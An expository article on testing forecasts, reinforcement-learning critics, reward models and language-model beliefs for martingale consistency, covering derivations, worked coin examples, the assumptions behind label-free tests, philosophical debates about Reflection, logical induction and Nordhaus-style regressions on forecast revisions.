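# Testing value estimates and AI forecasts for martingale consistency

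## Forecasts, value estimates and the martingale property

Forecasts and other estimates that change over time are martingale consistent if the expected next estimate, given what the forecaster knows now, equals the present estimate. Mathematicians call a sequence of random numbers with this property a martingale. A forecaster who expects to hold a higher estimate tomorrow already has grounds for it, so she should adopt it today. Once she has taken all her information into account, only news she cannot foresee will change her estimate, and those changes will be zero on average.

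*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes an imaginary voter, Abigail, who follows a US presidential election. Her probability of a Republican win starts at 35%, rises to 54% and then 78% after two shocking revelations, and drops to 44% after an economic forecast. A series of forecasts like this, made over time for one fixed event or quantity, is a forecast path, and each change along it is a revision. Even without knowing the right probabilities, we can test whether Abigail's revisions look like those of a person who uses information well. Such tests are label-free, meaning they don't require knowing the true outcome. Economists developed them for human forecasters and markets, and AI researchers have since adopted them. For example, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tests whether a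 language-model agent searching for the best candidate in a set of options revises its beliefs in ways that were predictable from its earlier information.

### The two-coin example

Someone draws a coin that is either fair or biased, each with probability 1/2. The fair coin lands heads 50% of the time and the biased coin 80%. A forecaster gives the probability that the coin is biased before any toss and again after one.

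Before the toss, her probability that the coin is biased is 0.5. The coin is biased and lands heads with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and it is fair and lands heads with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total probability of heads is therefore 0.65. If the coin lands heads, her probability that it is biased rises to 0.40/0.65, or about 0.615. If it lands tails, that probability falls to 0.10/0.35, or about 0.286.

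| Toss | Probability of the toss | Estimate afterwards | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.65 | 0.615 | +0.115 |
| Tails | 0.35 | 0.286 | −0.214 |

The average of the two later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, is 0.65 × 0.615 + 0.35 × 0.286 = 0.5, which equals her starting estimate. The same is true of the second toss. After one head, another head has probability 0.685 and would raise her estimate to 0.719, while a tail would lower it to 0.390. The weighted average is 0.615, her estimate after the first head.

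Suppose a forecaster overreacts to heads, raising her estimate to 0.70 instead of 0.615, but handles tails correctly. Her average estimate after the toss is 0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.286, or 0.555. Her revisions therefore average +0.055 instead of zero, a drift that anyone could have calculated beforehand. A tester who recorded her estimates over a few thousand first tosses, each with a freshly drawn coin, would see the drift without learning which coins were biased.

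### Definition and derivation

The conditional expectation of a quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability given the available information. If $Y$ is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not, the conditional expectation of $Y$ is the conditional probability of the event.

Write $\mathcal{F}_n$ for the information available at time $n$. Information grows: whatever is in $\mathcal{F}_n$ is also in $\mathcal{F}_{n+1}$, so the forecaster forgets nothing. Her estimate at time $n$ is $X_n = E[Y \mid \mathcal{F}_n]$, and the martingale property is the equation $E[X_{n+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_n] = X_n$. The derivation takes two lines:

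$$E[X_{n+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_n] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid \mathcal{F}_{n+1}] \;\big|\; \mathcal{F}_n\big]$$

$$= E[Y \mid \mathcal{F}_n] = X_n.$$

The first line writes out the definition of $X_{n+1}$. The second applies the law of iterated expectations, by which averaging in two stages gives the same answer as averaging once. For example, averaging the mean heights of a school's classes, weighted by class size, gives the mean height of all its pupils. In the coin example, the two possible outcomes of the toss correspond to the classes.

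The equation can also be understood through gambling. In *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, the mathematician David Aldous (2013) treats a martingale as the fortune of a gambler who makes only fair bets, so that her expected gain on the next bet, given everything so far, is zero. A forecast path then resembles the price of a contract that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If a trader could tell that the price would be higher tomorrow on average, she would profit on average by buying today.

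Aldous is also careful about where the mathematics stops. The theorem covers conditional probabilities, for any event and any growing body of information. But nobody who forecasts an election first lists every combination of events that might occur, assigns each a probability, and then strikes out the ones that failed to happen. He therefore calls it a hypothesis that prices in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, behave like martingales, and he looks to data to check it. The outputs of a neural network are in the same position. The network produces a number, and whether that number behaves like a conditional expectation is an empirical matter. (Passing is weaker than being right, since a forecaster who answers 50% forever never drifts.)

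Readers of the rationalist literature will know the result under another name. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives it for a hypothesis $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$ that may or may not turn up:

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E).$$

The left side is the probability before looking, and the right side is the average probability after looking. LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, has a wiki entry also titled *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. It lists "law of total expectation" and "law of iterated expectations" as other names for the principle.

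Yudkowsky's example of a violation comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches try to seem virtuous. Both findings raise the probability of guilt, so the average probability after the evidence is higher than the probability before it, which the equation rules out. A judge who knew he would reason this way should have been more confident of the accused's guilt before asking about her life, or else admitted that one of the two answers counts in her favour.

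### Large revisions and foreseeable ones

The martingale property does not limit how far a single revision can go. Augenblick and Rabin note that a rational forecaster can move from 5% to 100%, but with probability at most 5%. Because the estimate cannot fall below zero, a larger chance of reaching 100% would raise the expected next estimate above 5%.

The martingale property requires the expected revision to be zero, but the more likely direction of a revision can still be predictable. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and will learn the answer tomorrow. She is 95% sure that her estimate will fall, but her expected revision is zero because the likely fall is 5 points and the unlikely rise is 95. In the coin example, too, the estimate rises 65% of the time, but the upward step is smaller than the downward one, so the average revision is still zero.

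Informal statements of the property often confuse the direction of revisions with their average. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, a study of how language models change their beliefs while reasoning, write that "the direction of belief updates should not be predictable in advance". Taken literally, that would wrongly count the forecaster at 5% as inconsistent. Their formal condition correctly requires an average revision of zero at every starting probability. They also tried predicting only the direction of each revision, but dropped this test because it ignored magnitude and gave results that looked random.

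Paths that obey the property can look surprisingly volatile. Aldous shows this with an election among several candidates, each with a market price between 0 and 100 that represents the percentage chance of winning. Suppose every price starts below 20, and follow one candidate's price from its starting value $x$ until it either reaches 20 or drops to 0 for good. A fair bet stays fair whenever the gambler chooses to stop, so the average price at that moment must still be $x$, and her chance of ever reaching 20 is $x/20$. The starting prices sum to 100, so the expected number of candidates who reach 20 is five. Since only one can win, an average of four candidates should rise to a one-in-five chance and later collapse, even if the market prices in all news correctly. Aldous raised this because commentators on the 2012 Republican primaries assumed that unusually many candidates had surged and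 faded.

### Critics, reward models and forecasts of events

AI systems produce several sorts of estimate to which the argument applies. The oldest comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its introductory course on the subject, defines the basic terms. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The return is the total reward over a whole run. Many systems discount that total by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. OpenAI justifies discounting intuitively, because cash now is better than cash later, and mathematically, because an endless sum of undiscounted rewards may have no finite total. The value of a state is the expected return for an agent that starts there and follows a given policy. A critic is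 a learned function that predicts this value.

A critic's raw outputs need two corrections before anyone can test them for drift. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a certain reward of 10 lies two steps ahead. The correct values are 8.1 now, 9 at the next step and 10 at the step after, a rise that anyone could foresee and that comes entirely from discounting. Once the agent has collected the reward, the value of what remains drops, just as foreseeably. The right comparison follows from the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state equals the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state:

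$$V(s) = E\big[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\big].$$

The tester compares the critic's present estimate with the reward received plus the discounted next estimate. The difference is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which averages zero for a consistent critic. The expectation refers to one policy, and if the agent starts to behave differently, the correct values change too.

Reward models belong to the training of language models. Such a model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which developers use to steer the language model towards answers that people prefer. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, sets out the usual training recipe. The data are pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one, and the training loss for each pair is

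$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^w$ the preferred answer, $y^l$ the rejected one, $r$ the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is the preferred one. The loss uses only the score at the last token of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model also outputs a number at every earlier token, but the standard recipe puts no constraint on those numbers, and Nikulkov describes them as noise.

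Nikulkov argues that the score at an intermediate token should be the expected final score given the text so far. Such scores form a forecast path, and the martingale property follows from the derivation above with the final score in place of $Y$. As with critics, the expectation depends on the policy that writes the rest of the answer, and the score measures how the answer will probably turn out, which can differ from the quality of the part already written. A clumsy opening lowers the score only slightly if the policy nearly always recovers from it. Because the true reward cannot be observed, Nikulkov's target is the model's own final score, so a path can be consistent even if that final score is wrong.

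Developers use process reward models to score each step of a partial solution in mathematics and other multi-step work. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the ideal score after a step as the probability that the final answer is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. If a language model solves a problem 60% of the time, the ideal score starts at 0.6 and ends at 1 if the final answer is correct or 0 if it is wrong.

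The last kind of estimate is a language model's probability for a future event, such as an election result. The model produces a path of estimates when it answers the same question again after fresh news, or when its confidence shifts during long reasoning. To study the second kind of path, He and colleagues used questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Polymarket, a prediction market. They took the very beginning of a model's output as its earlier belief and the very end as its later one, and had a separate language model assign each a number from 0 to 1.

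### Calibration, the Brier score and missing outcomes

The usual ways to grade probability forecasts require known outcomes. Calibration measures how closely the stated probabilities match the frequencies with which events occur. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, which are coded 1 for events that happened and 0 for those that did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

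Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25. In the coin example, that is the best expected score before the toss, and the correct estimates after one toss improve it to about 0.225. The Brier score reflects this improvement because it rewards distinguishing more likely cases from less likely ones, as well as calibration. Calibration alone would not show it, because both the constant 0.5 and the estimates after the toss are calibrated over many draws.

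Computing either measure requires knowing the outcome. For a forecast about 2040, that means a long wait, whereas a forecast updated monthly for ten years provides 119 revisions that can be studied before any outcome is known. To learn the true success probability of a half-finished proof, a developer has to have the language model complete it many times, check every result, and repeat the process for the next step. Some questions never get an agreed answer. He et al. included posts from r/ChangeMyView, a discussion board where people state strongly held opinions and invite counterarguments, and no later event will settle most of those disagreements.

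Even a known outcome is weak evidence about a single path of forecasts, since a 70% forecast that fails may have been the right forecast. Ideally, a tester would compare each forecast with the probability a perfect reasoner would have given at that moment, but this is seldom available outside the laboratory. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, met this problem when they moved from an experiment, where they had set the strength of every signal, to betting and option markets, where they did not directly know how informative each piece of news was. They used a consequence of the martingale property because it holds whatever process generates the news. He et al. had a similar motive, but they also computed Brier scores on questions with known answers to test whether models that violate the property more are also less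 accurate.

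## What the requirement assumes and what passing it shows

The martingale property is a theorem about conditional expectations, whereas a tester has a file of recorded estimates and computes the average revision in it. Getting from "this forecaster is rational" to "her recorded revisions average zero" takes five premises:

1. Her reports state her expectations.
2. She forgets nothing between one report and the next.
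3. All the reports on a path concern the same quantity.
4. The tester did not pick the paths by how they turned out.
5. Her own probabilities match the frequencies in the cases over which the tester averages.

Any of these assumptions can fail even if she reasons correctly, and the tester may then measure a drift that is not her fault.

### Reports, memory and a fixed quantity

People often report something other than an expectation. Suppose a repair will cost £10,000 with probability 0.9 and £110,000 with probability 0.1. The expected cost is £20,000, but the median is £10,000, and many builders would quote the median. Tomorrow the builder will open the wall and learn the true cost, which averages £20,000. The quote therefore rises by £10,000 on average, even though the builder's original probabilities were correct.

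Market prices can also differ from traders' expectations. One commenter on *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts and some other issues*, a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman about his 2020 election model, pointed out that real option prices are not martingales because they include risk premia (the extra return that traders want for bearing risk). Reported beliefs also differ from actual expectations when they are recorded with noise.

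In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) retells William Talbott's example of a forecaster who forgets. You are eating spaghetti tonight and are certain of it. Later, you will have forgotten the meal and will remember only that you eat spaghetti on 10% of nights. You can foresee now that your probability of having eaten it tonight will then be 10%.

Over many nights the average revision in this example is zero, because the estimate falls by 90 points on the 10% of nights with spaghetti and rises by 10 on the other 90%. But anyone who knows the present estimate can predict the next revision exactly. A tester would miss this pattern by looking only at the overall average, but could find it by sorting the revisions by starting estimate. To account for forgetting, Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, keeps the forward-looking rule for learning and adds a backward-looking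 rule for forgetting.

It is easy to break the premise that all the forecasts are of the same fixed quantity by accident. A reader, Edward Yu, suggested to Gelman that election forecasts that shouldn't be treated as betting odds might be estimates of who would win an election held today. Gelman replied that his model forecasts opinion on election day. The result of "an election held today" is a different quantity each day. If a party's lead usually shrinks in the weeks after its convention, correct estimates of its lead in an election held today will predictably shrink too, while a forecast for election day should already allow for the shrinkage.

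### Questions that stay open

Suppose a forecaster knows that an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next ten months, spread evenly at 1% for each month. If the first month passes without the event, 9 percentage points remain out of the 99 still possible, so her forecast falls to 0.09/0.99, or 9.1%. After five months without the event, it is 5.3%.

| Months passed | Events so far | Forecast where the event has not happened | Average over all 1,000 |
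|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 10 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 50 | 5.3% | 10% |
| 9 | 90 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 0% | 10% |

The forecaster is perfect, but a tester who looks only at open questions sees every forecast fall every month and may well conclude that she starts too high and corrects herself too slowly. Ten of the 1,000 questions left the sample in the first month because the event happened, and their forecasts went from 10% to 100%. With those questions included, the average forecast after the first month is 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 9.1%, which is still 10%.

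Label-free testers are especially prone to this error because their methods are most useful on unresolved questions. They can avoid it by fixing the list of questions at the start and recording each resolved question at 0% or 100% from then on. This uses the outcomes of any questions that resolve early, so a test that includes such questions is not fully label-free.

Choosing paths by the final answer distorts the test even more. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) contrasts two averages of a Bayesian's belief in a hypothesis. The average over all possibilities, weighted by her prior, stays level as observations come in, while the average over only the cases where the hypothesis is true rises with each observation. In the two-coin example, the forecaster's probability that the coin is biased goes from 0.5 to an average of 0.8 × 0.615 + 0.2 × 0.286, or 0.549, among draws of the biased coin, and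 to 0.451 among draws of the fair coin. Someone who studied only the forecasts of wars that later broke out would likewise find an upward drift, even if the forecasts were flawless.

A tester can select questions using any information the forecaster had at time $n$ without biasing the test, because the martingale property holds given that information. For example, the tester may keep only the questions on which her forecast was above 80% on a certain date, provided the tester then follows all of them.

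### A flawless updater with a wrong prior

The last premise on the list is the one that causes the most confusion, because "expected" can refer to two different averages. Write $P$ for the forecaster's own probabilities and $Q$ for the frequencies in the world. Coherence by her own lights is the equation

$$E_P[X_{n+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_n] = X_n,$$

and the tester measures whether

$$E_Q[X_{n+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_n] = X_n.$$

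The two-coin example can separate them. The forecaster believes that half the coins in the bag are biased, but in fact nine in ten are. She starts at 0.5 and applies Bayes' rule correctly, moving to 0.615 or 0.286 as before, so her expected revision is zero under her own beliefs. Heads actually comes up 77% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5), so her average estimate after the toss is about 0.54, and the tester records a drift of +0.04.

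Her average estimate can shift even if she is right about how many coins in the bag are biased. If half are biased, as she believes, but those coins land heads 95% of the time instead of 80%, heads comes up on 72.5% of tosses and her average estimate rises to about 0.525.

*Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (2024) presents an economic model of how researchers learn and includes a comparison with a researcher who updates correctly from a wrong model. She never questions her model, so she expects her beliefs to be a martingale. An outsider who starts from the same prior but uses all the information correctly expects her beliefs to drift. She cannot notice this drift by examining her own expectations.

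An observer could explain away nearly any amount of drift in this way. Imagine a large group of forecasters who all give an event a 50% chance and a month later all give it 80%. Their estimates could still be coherent, even though the change looks like a gross violation. Suppose each forecaster had expected a good report with probability 5/8, which would raise her estimate to 80%, and a fatal one with probability 3/8, which would lower it to zero. Her expected estimate was then 5/8 × 80%, or 50%, as coherence requires. All the forecasters then received the good report, because the fatal one was never going to come.

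Molavi (2025) shows in *Misspecified Bayesianism* that, in general, a sequence of beliefs is consistent with Bayesian updating from a possibly wrong model if the prior is a mixture of the average later belief and some other distribution. In the example, the prior mixes five parts of the 80% belief with three parts of certainty that the event will not happen. When there are finitely many possible answers and the forecaster gave each of them some probability at the start, such a mixture always exists, so the condition excludes nothing. It does exclude a forecaster who gives an event zero probability and later comes to believe in it. Molavi concludes that the results "cast doubt on the feasibility of testing Bayesian updating in many environments".

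If the observer requires the forecaster's model of her signals to be correct, Molavi's condition reduces to the martingale property. Citing work by Molavi, He et al. call that property the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, but the description fits only forecasters whose model is correct.

A measured drift can come from bad updating or a bad model, and the revisions alone don't show which. In a laboratory, the experimenter can draw the coins and tell the forecaster the true proportions, which leaves bad updating as the likely explanation. Outside the laboratory, calling the forecaster "irrational" claims more than the data support. I think this limitation matters less when the estimates come from a machine that somebody wants to use, because an estimate that will rise by four points on average is four points too low compared with the next one, whichever fault caused it.

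Some commenters under Gelman's post went further and argued that being a martingale is a property of a probability measure, so nobody can test for it from a series of published forecasts alone. One imagined a forecaster tracking a piece of falling space junk that may wipe out a few states before the election, and a rival who already knows who will win. The tracker's forecasts are a martingale under her own measure, but the rival can still make money from her.

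That is correct about the mathematics, but the series can still be tested. Another commenter considered a forecast that jumps every few days from 1% to 99% and back. By the fair-bet argument in the example of the candidates, a coherent forecaster at 1% must put her chance of ever reaching 99% at no more than 0.01/0.99, or about 1%. The same limit applies to her chance of ever returning from 99% to 1%. By her own forecasts, then, a single round trip has a probability of at most about one in 10,000, and after a few of them she ought to doubt her model, even without a rival to compare it with.

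### Must a rational forecaster expect no drift?

The forecasters discussed so far expected zero revision to their own forecasts. Philosophers and statisticians have long disputed whether rationality requires this. The statistician Michael Goldstein proposed the requirement in *The Prevision of a Prevision* (1983), where "prevision" means expectation, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen did so in *Belief and the Will* (1984).

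The difficulty is that a conditional probability is not the same as a future opinion. In a later set of slides, *Temporal coherence*, Goldstein explains $P(B \mid A)$ as today's fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if $B$ happens, with a refund if $A$ does not. Someone who sets that price is not committed to any particular opinion after learning $A$. Their probabilities can be coherent today and coherent tomorrow without any connection between the two sets.

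Goldstein supplies the connection with a principle about preferences. If you know now, as a matter of logic, that at some later time you will not strictly prefer penalty $B$ to penalty $A$, you should not strictly prefer $B$ to $A$ today. The martingale property follows in a few lines. Let $X$ be the expectation of $Y$ that the forecaster will hold tomorrow, and let $c$ be any number except zero. Offer her a choice between the penalties $(Y-X)^2$ and $(Y-X-c)^2$. Tomorrow she will know $X$ and will choose $(Y-X)^2$, because her expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. She knows this today, so by the principle

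$$E[(Y-X)^2] \le E[(Y-X-c)^2] = E[(Y-X)^2] - 2c\,E[Y-X] + c^2.$$

This can hold for every $c$, positive or negative and however small, only if $E[Y-X] = 0$. Her expectation today of tomorrow's expectation therefore equals her expectation today of $Y$. The argument does not use Bayes' rule, so the conclusion also covers a forecaster who forms tomorrow's opinion by hunch. Goldstein calls the principle weak and often reasonable, but denies that rationality requires it, since Jekyll may have good grounds to think Hyde's judgement inferior.

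Van Fraassen's version, which he named Reflection, is stronger. It requires a forecaster's probability for $A$, on the supposition that her later probability will be $r$, to be $r$. He defended it with a Dutch book, a set of bets that the forecaster considers fair individually but that together lose her money in every case. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her probability for $A$ will be 0.8 tomorrow, but on that supposition she gives $A$ only 0.6 today. She sells a bookmaker a ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if $A$ is true, and they agree to cancel the sale if her estimate tomorrow is not 0.8. They also make an even bet of $0.10, which she wins if tomorrow's estimate is 0.8 and loses otherwise. If the estimate is 0.8, she buys the ticket back for $0.80, losing $0.20 on the ticket and winning $0.10 on the side bet. If it is anything else, the ticket sale is cancelled and she loses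 the side bet, so she loses $0.10 in either case.

*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) reports that most philosophers find Reflection implausible, and Briggs collects six kinds of counterexample. In the best known, from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain you will take it, Reflection requires you to be 99% confident now. Critics also often cited Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would ruin his judgement. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to them with a more general version of the principle and an argument that does not use Dutch books.

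Briggs's own repair limits the rule. You should obey Reflection if you are certain that you will take in only true evidence and will update on it by conditional probability. If you expect to fall short, you should subtract the expected error:

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = r) = r - D_r,$$

where $D_r$ is the average amount by which a later probability of $r$ will exceed what the evidence supports. The sure loss in van Fraassen's bets then reveals what Briggs calls self-doubt, which is a different failing from incoherence. A person who suspects that her later beliefs will be faulty can be quite right.

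Patrick Maher's example of Persi the magician shows how the correction works and how you can violate Reflection while satisfying the martingale property. You are 90% sure that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and if he doesn't know, he will guess. He is so eloquent that you will believe him completely either way. If he reports heads, your probability will go to 1, but it should be 0.95 (90% for knowledge and 5% for a lucky guess), so $D_1$ is 0.05 and you violate Reflection. Yet he is equally likely to report tails, which will send your probability of heads to 0. Your expected next estimate is therefore 0.5, the same as your current one, because the overreactions in the two directions cancel. You can detect the error only by checking your certainties against the coin, which shows that they are right 95% of the time.

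Briggs rejects one of the counterexamples. In it, a scientist has strong evidence for a ground-breaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and are right to. Briggs says she should lower her confidence now, though it may seem that she should wait for the contrary evidence. Briggs's reason is that the scientist has no grounds for thinking the coming evidence false or her response to it poor. This seems right, and of all the counterexamples, this one most resembles ordinary forecasting.

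The dispute affects the interpretation of a measured drift more than the measurement itself. In the LSQ case, the tester would find an enormous upward revision caused by a real defect in the later estimate. The revision is only the difference between two estimates, so the tester needs other evidence to tell which one is wrong.

### Thinking without new evidence

The standard derivation is of little help in deciding whether the rule applies to a language model that reasons about a question for ten minutes without searching for anything, and so learns no new facts about the world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates why with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a statement can't be less probable than one that implies it, so a perfect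 Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Her estimate never changes while she thinks, because she has already drawn every conclusion.

Real reasoners are uncertain about such claims and reduce the uncertainty by working through them. A sensible reasoner gives a 10% probability to the digit being a 7, then computes the digit and moves to 0% or 100%. Over many digits, her probabilities after computing average 10%, so her revisions average zero even though she received no outside evidence.

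Garrabrant and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem. They describe an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and refines these probabilities day by day, while a slow deductive process proves theorems. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time (roughly, efficiently) can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. The trader is the one from the gambling interpretation of martingales, but with limited computing power.

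Their result on future beliefs has the title "No Expected Net Update":

$$P_n(\phi_n) \approx_n E_n\big[P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big].$$

Here $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ is a sequence of sentences that a computer can list efficiently, $f(n)$ is a day later than $n$, and $\approx_n$ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The reasoner's probability on day $n$ thus approaches its expectation of the probability it will assign later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter treatment, describes the theorem as meaning that the reasoner does not, on net, expect future error in a particular direction.

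*Logical Induction* also proves a counterpart of Reflection. Conditional on later giving a sentence a probability above 95%, a logical inductor gives that sentence a probability of roughly 95% or more now. The theorem has to allow for sentences about the reasoner itself, such as "on day $f(n)$ this sentence will have a probability below 0.5". If the sentence's probability on that day is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the reasoner should not defer to its later self about it.

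The theorem on net updates concerns the reasoner's own expectation, so it does not by itself show that measured revisions average zero. Other results in the same work partly address this. If the reasoner can learn the true answers soon enough, the average gap between its estimates and the truth tends to zero, however the tester weights the cases, as long as the weights can be generated efficiently from the reasoner's own prices. Without such feedback, the average gap is only guaranteed to keep returning close to zero.

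These guarantees hold only in the limit. A logical inductor's probability for any single sentence may be far off on any given day, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a language model's probability at the start of its reasoning must equal its average probability at the end. It does suggest a standard for deciding which drifts count as faults. A limited reasoner can't fairly be criticized for missing a pattern that only a much more powerful one could detect, but it can be for a pattern that a straight line through a few hundred revisions captures, since it could have corrected for that with very little computation.

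### What a pass establishes

Suppose now that all five premises hold, and that a series of estimates $X_0, X_1, \dots, X_N$ passes at every step. If the last estimate also equals the true outcome, $X_N = Y$, every estimate on the path was exactly right given the information. This requirement on the last estimate is the terminal condition. The proof applies the martingale equation repeatedly, using the law of iterated expectations each time:

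$$X_n = E[X_{n+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_n] = E[X_{n+2} \mid \mathcal{F}_n] = \dots = E[X_N \mid \mathcal{F}_n] = E[Y \mid \mathcal{F}_n].$$

The expectations are real-world averages, and $\mathcal{F}_n$ is whatever information the tester checked the revisions against. If that was only the history of the estimates, passing shows only that, among paths with the same history up to a 70% forecast, the event happens 70% of the time. The forecasts are then calibrated, but the forecaster may have ignored most of the news.

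Without the terminal condition the conclusion collapses, and simple addition shows why. The revisions on a path, including the last one to the true outcome, add up to the distance from the first estimate to the outcome. Taking averages,

$$E[Y] - E[X_0] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} E[X_{n+1} - X_n].$$

The bias of the starting estimate is the sum of the drifts at each step, but the equation doesn't determine how the bias is divided among the steps. The forecaster with the wrong idea of the bag starts at 0.5 when the truth is 0.9, a bias of 0.40. If she sees two tosses and then the coin's label, the first toss accounts for about 0.04 of the bias and the second for about 0.03, which leaves 0.33 for when she reads the label. A tester who checked only the two tosses would find less than a fifth of the bias.

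Adding ten points to every estimate before the outcome leaves the revisions between estimates unchanged, so the whole error appears in the last step, from the final estimate to the outcome. A label-free test doesn't use outcomes, so it leaves out that step and can't detect the error. It also can't detect when accurate forecasts are for the wrong event. For example, a perfect forecast of rain in Leeds, presented as a forecast for Lisbon, is a martingale until the day arrives.

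A forecaster who always answers 50% also passes. In the original coin example, where half the coins are biased, she passes even when the label is read, because her last step is up 50 points as often as it is down 50. To detect her mistake, a tester has to sort the cases by information she could have used but didn't, such as the result of the toss. Her last step averages +11.5 points among coins that landed heads, 61.5% of which are biased, and −21.4 points among coins that landed tails. She should have revised her forecast by these amounts after the toss.

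## Testing whether revisions can be predicted

The forecaster who always answers 50% fails only when a tester brings in the toss that she ignored. Most tests of martingale consistency work this way: the tester takes a fact that was available before the revision and checks whether it helps to predict the revision. Write $Z_n$ for any number that the tester can compute from the information available at time $n$. Martingale consistency requires that

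$$E\big[(X_{n+1} - X_n)\,Z_n\big] = 0.$$

The proof takes one step. Given the information at time $n$, $Z_n$ is a known constant and comes outside the expectation:

$$E\big[(X_{n+1} - X_n)\,Z_n \mid \mathcal{F}_n\big] = Z_n\,\big(E[X_{n+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_n] - X_n\big) = 0.$$

In betting terms, $Z_n$ is the stake. If the estimates are a martingale, a gambler who buys $Z_n$ contracts at today's price and sells them at tomorrow's makes no profit on average, whatever rule she uses to set the stake. Conversely, if her average profit is zero for every bounded $Z_n$, the estimates are a martingale. A tester can't try every $Z_n$, so which faults she can find depends on the $Z_n$ she chooses.

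### Choosing the predictor

With $Z_n = 1$, the condition is that the mean revision is zero. This test catches the forecaster who overreacted to heads, whose revisions averaged +0.055, but it misses errors that cancel across cases.

With $Z_n = X_n$, the tester asks whether the present estimate predicts its own revision. Because the mean revision is zero, the condition makes the covariance between the two zero, and so a straight line fitted to revisions against present estimates has a slope of

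$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_{n+1} - X_n,\; X_n)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_n)} = 0.$$

A negative slope means that high estimates tend to fall and low ones to rise, so the estimates were too extreme. A positive slope means that they were not extreme enough. (The Martingale Score that He and colleagues use for language models is a slope of this kind.)

Regnier (2014), in *Efficient probability sequences*, constructs an example in which this regression reveals a fault that the usual measures don't. Two imaginary forecasting systems each make two forecasts for every event. Both systems are calibrated at each date, and they have the same Brier scores, 0.240 for the first forecast and 0.160 for the second.

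| First forecast | Share of events | Average second forecast, system 1 | Average second forecast, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 60% | 44% |
| 40% | 70% | 40% | 46.9% |

System 2's mean revision is also zero, because the 16-point falls and the 6.9-point rises cancel. But a first forecast of 60% predicts a large drop. The second forecast has lost information that the first contained. Events whose forecasts went from 60% to 80% always happened, while those that went from 40% to 80% happened 72% of the time. Using both forecasts improves the second Brier score to 0.149. You need outcomes to compute these corrections, but you can detect the predictable drop without them.

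The third common choice is the previous revision, $Z_n = X_n - X_{n-1}$, which is known by time $n$. The slope is again zero for a martingale. If it is positive, revisions tend to continue in the same direction, which suggests that the forecaster responds to news too slowly. If it is negative, part of each revision tends to reverse.

### Nordhaus and weak efficiency

Economists usually trace this last regression to Nordhaus's *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). Nordhaus called forecasts weakly efficient if past revisions predict neither later revisions nor the final error. "Weak" means that the test uses only the forecaster's own past forecasts.

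Nordhaus tested forecasts of macroeconomic variables, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests. If the tests had been independent and the true correlations zero, the chance of 50 or more positive results would have been about 2 in 100 trillion. That figure overstates the evidence because the tests were surely not independent, since oil prices, energy use and the wider economy respond to much of the same news. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain so many positive results.

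In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (1984), Nordhaus and Durlauf had already examined about 1,200 adjustments made from 1978 to 1982 to the forecasts of four major forecasters and their consensus. They too found that forecasters processed news slowly.

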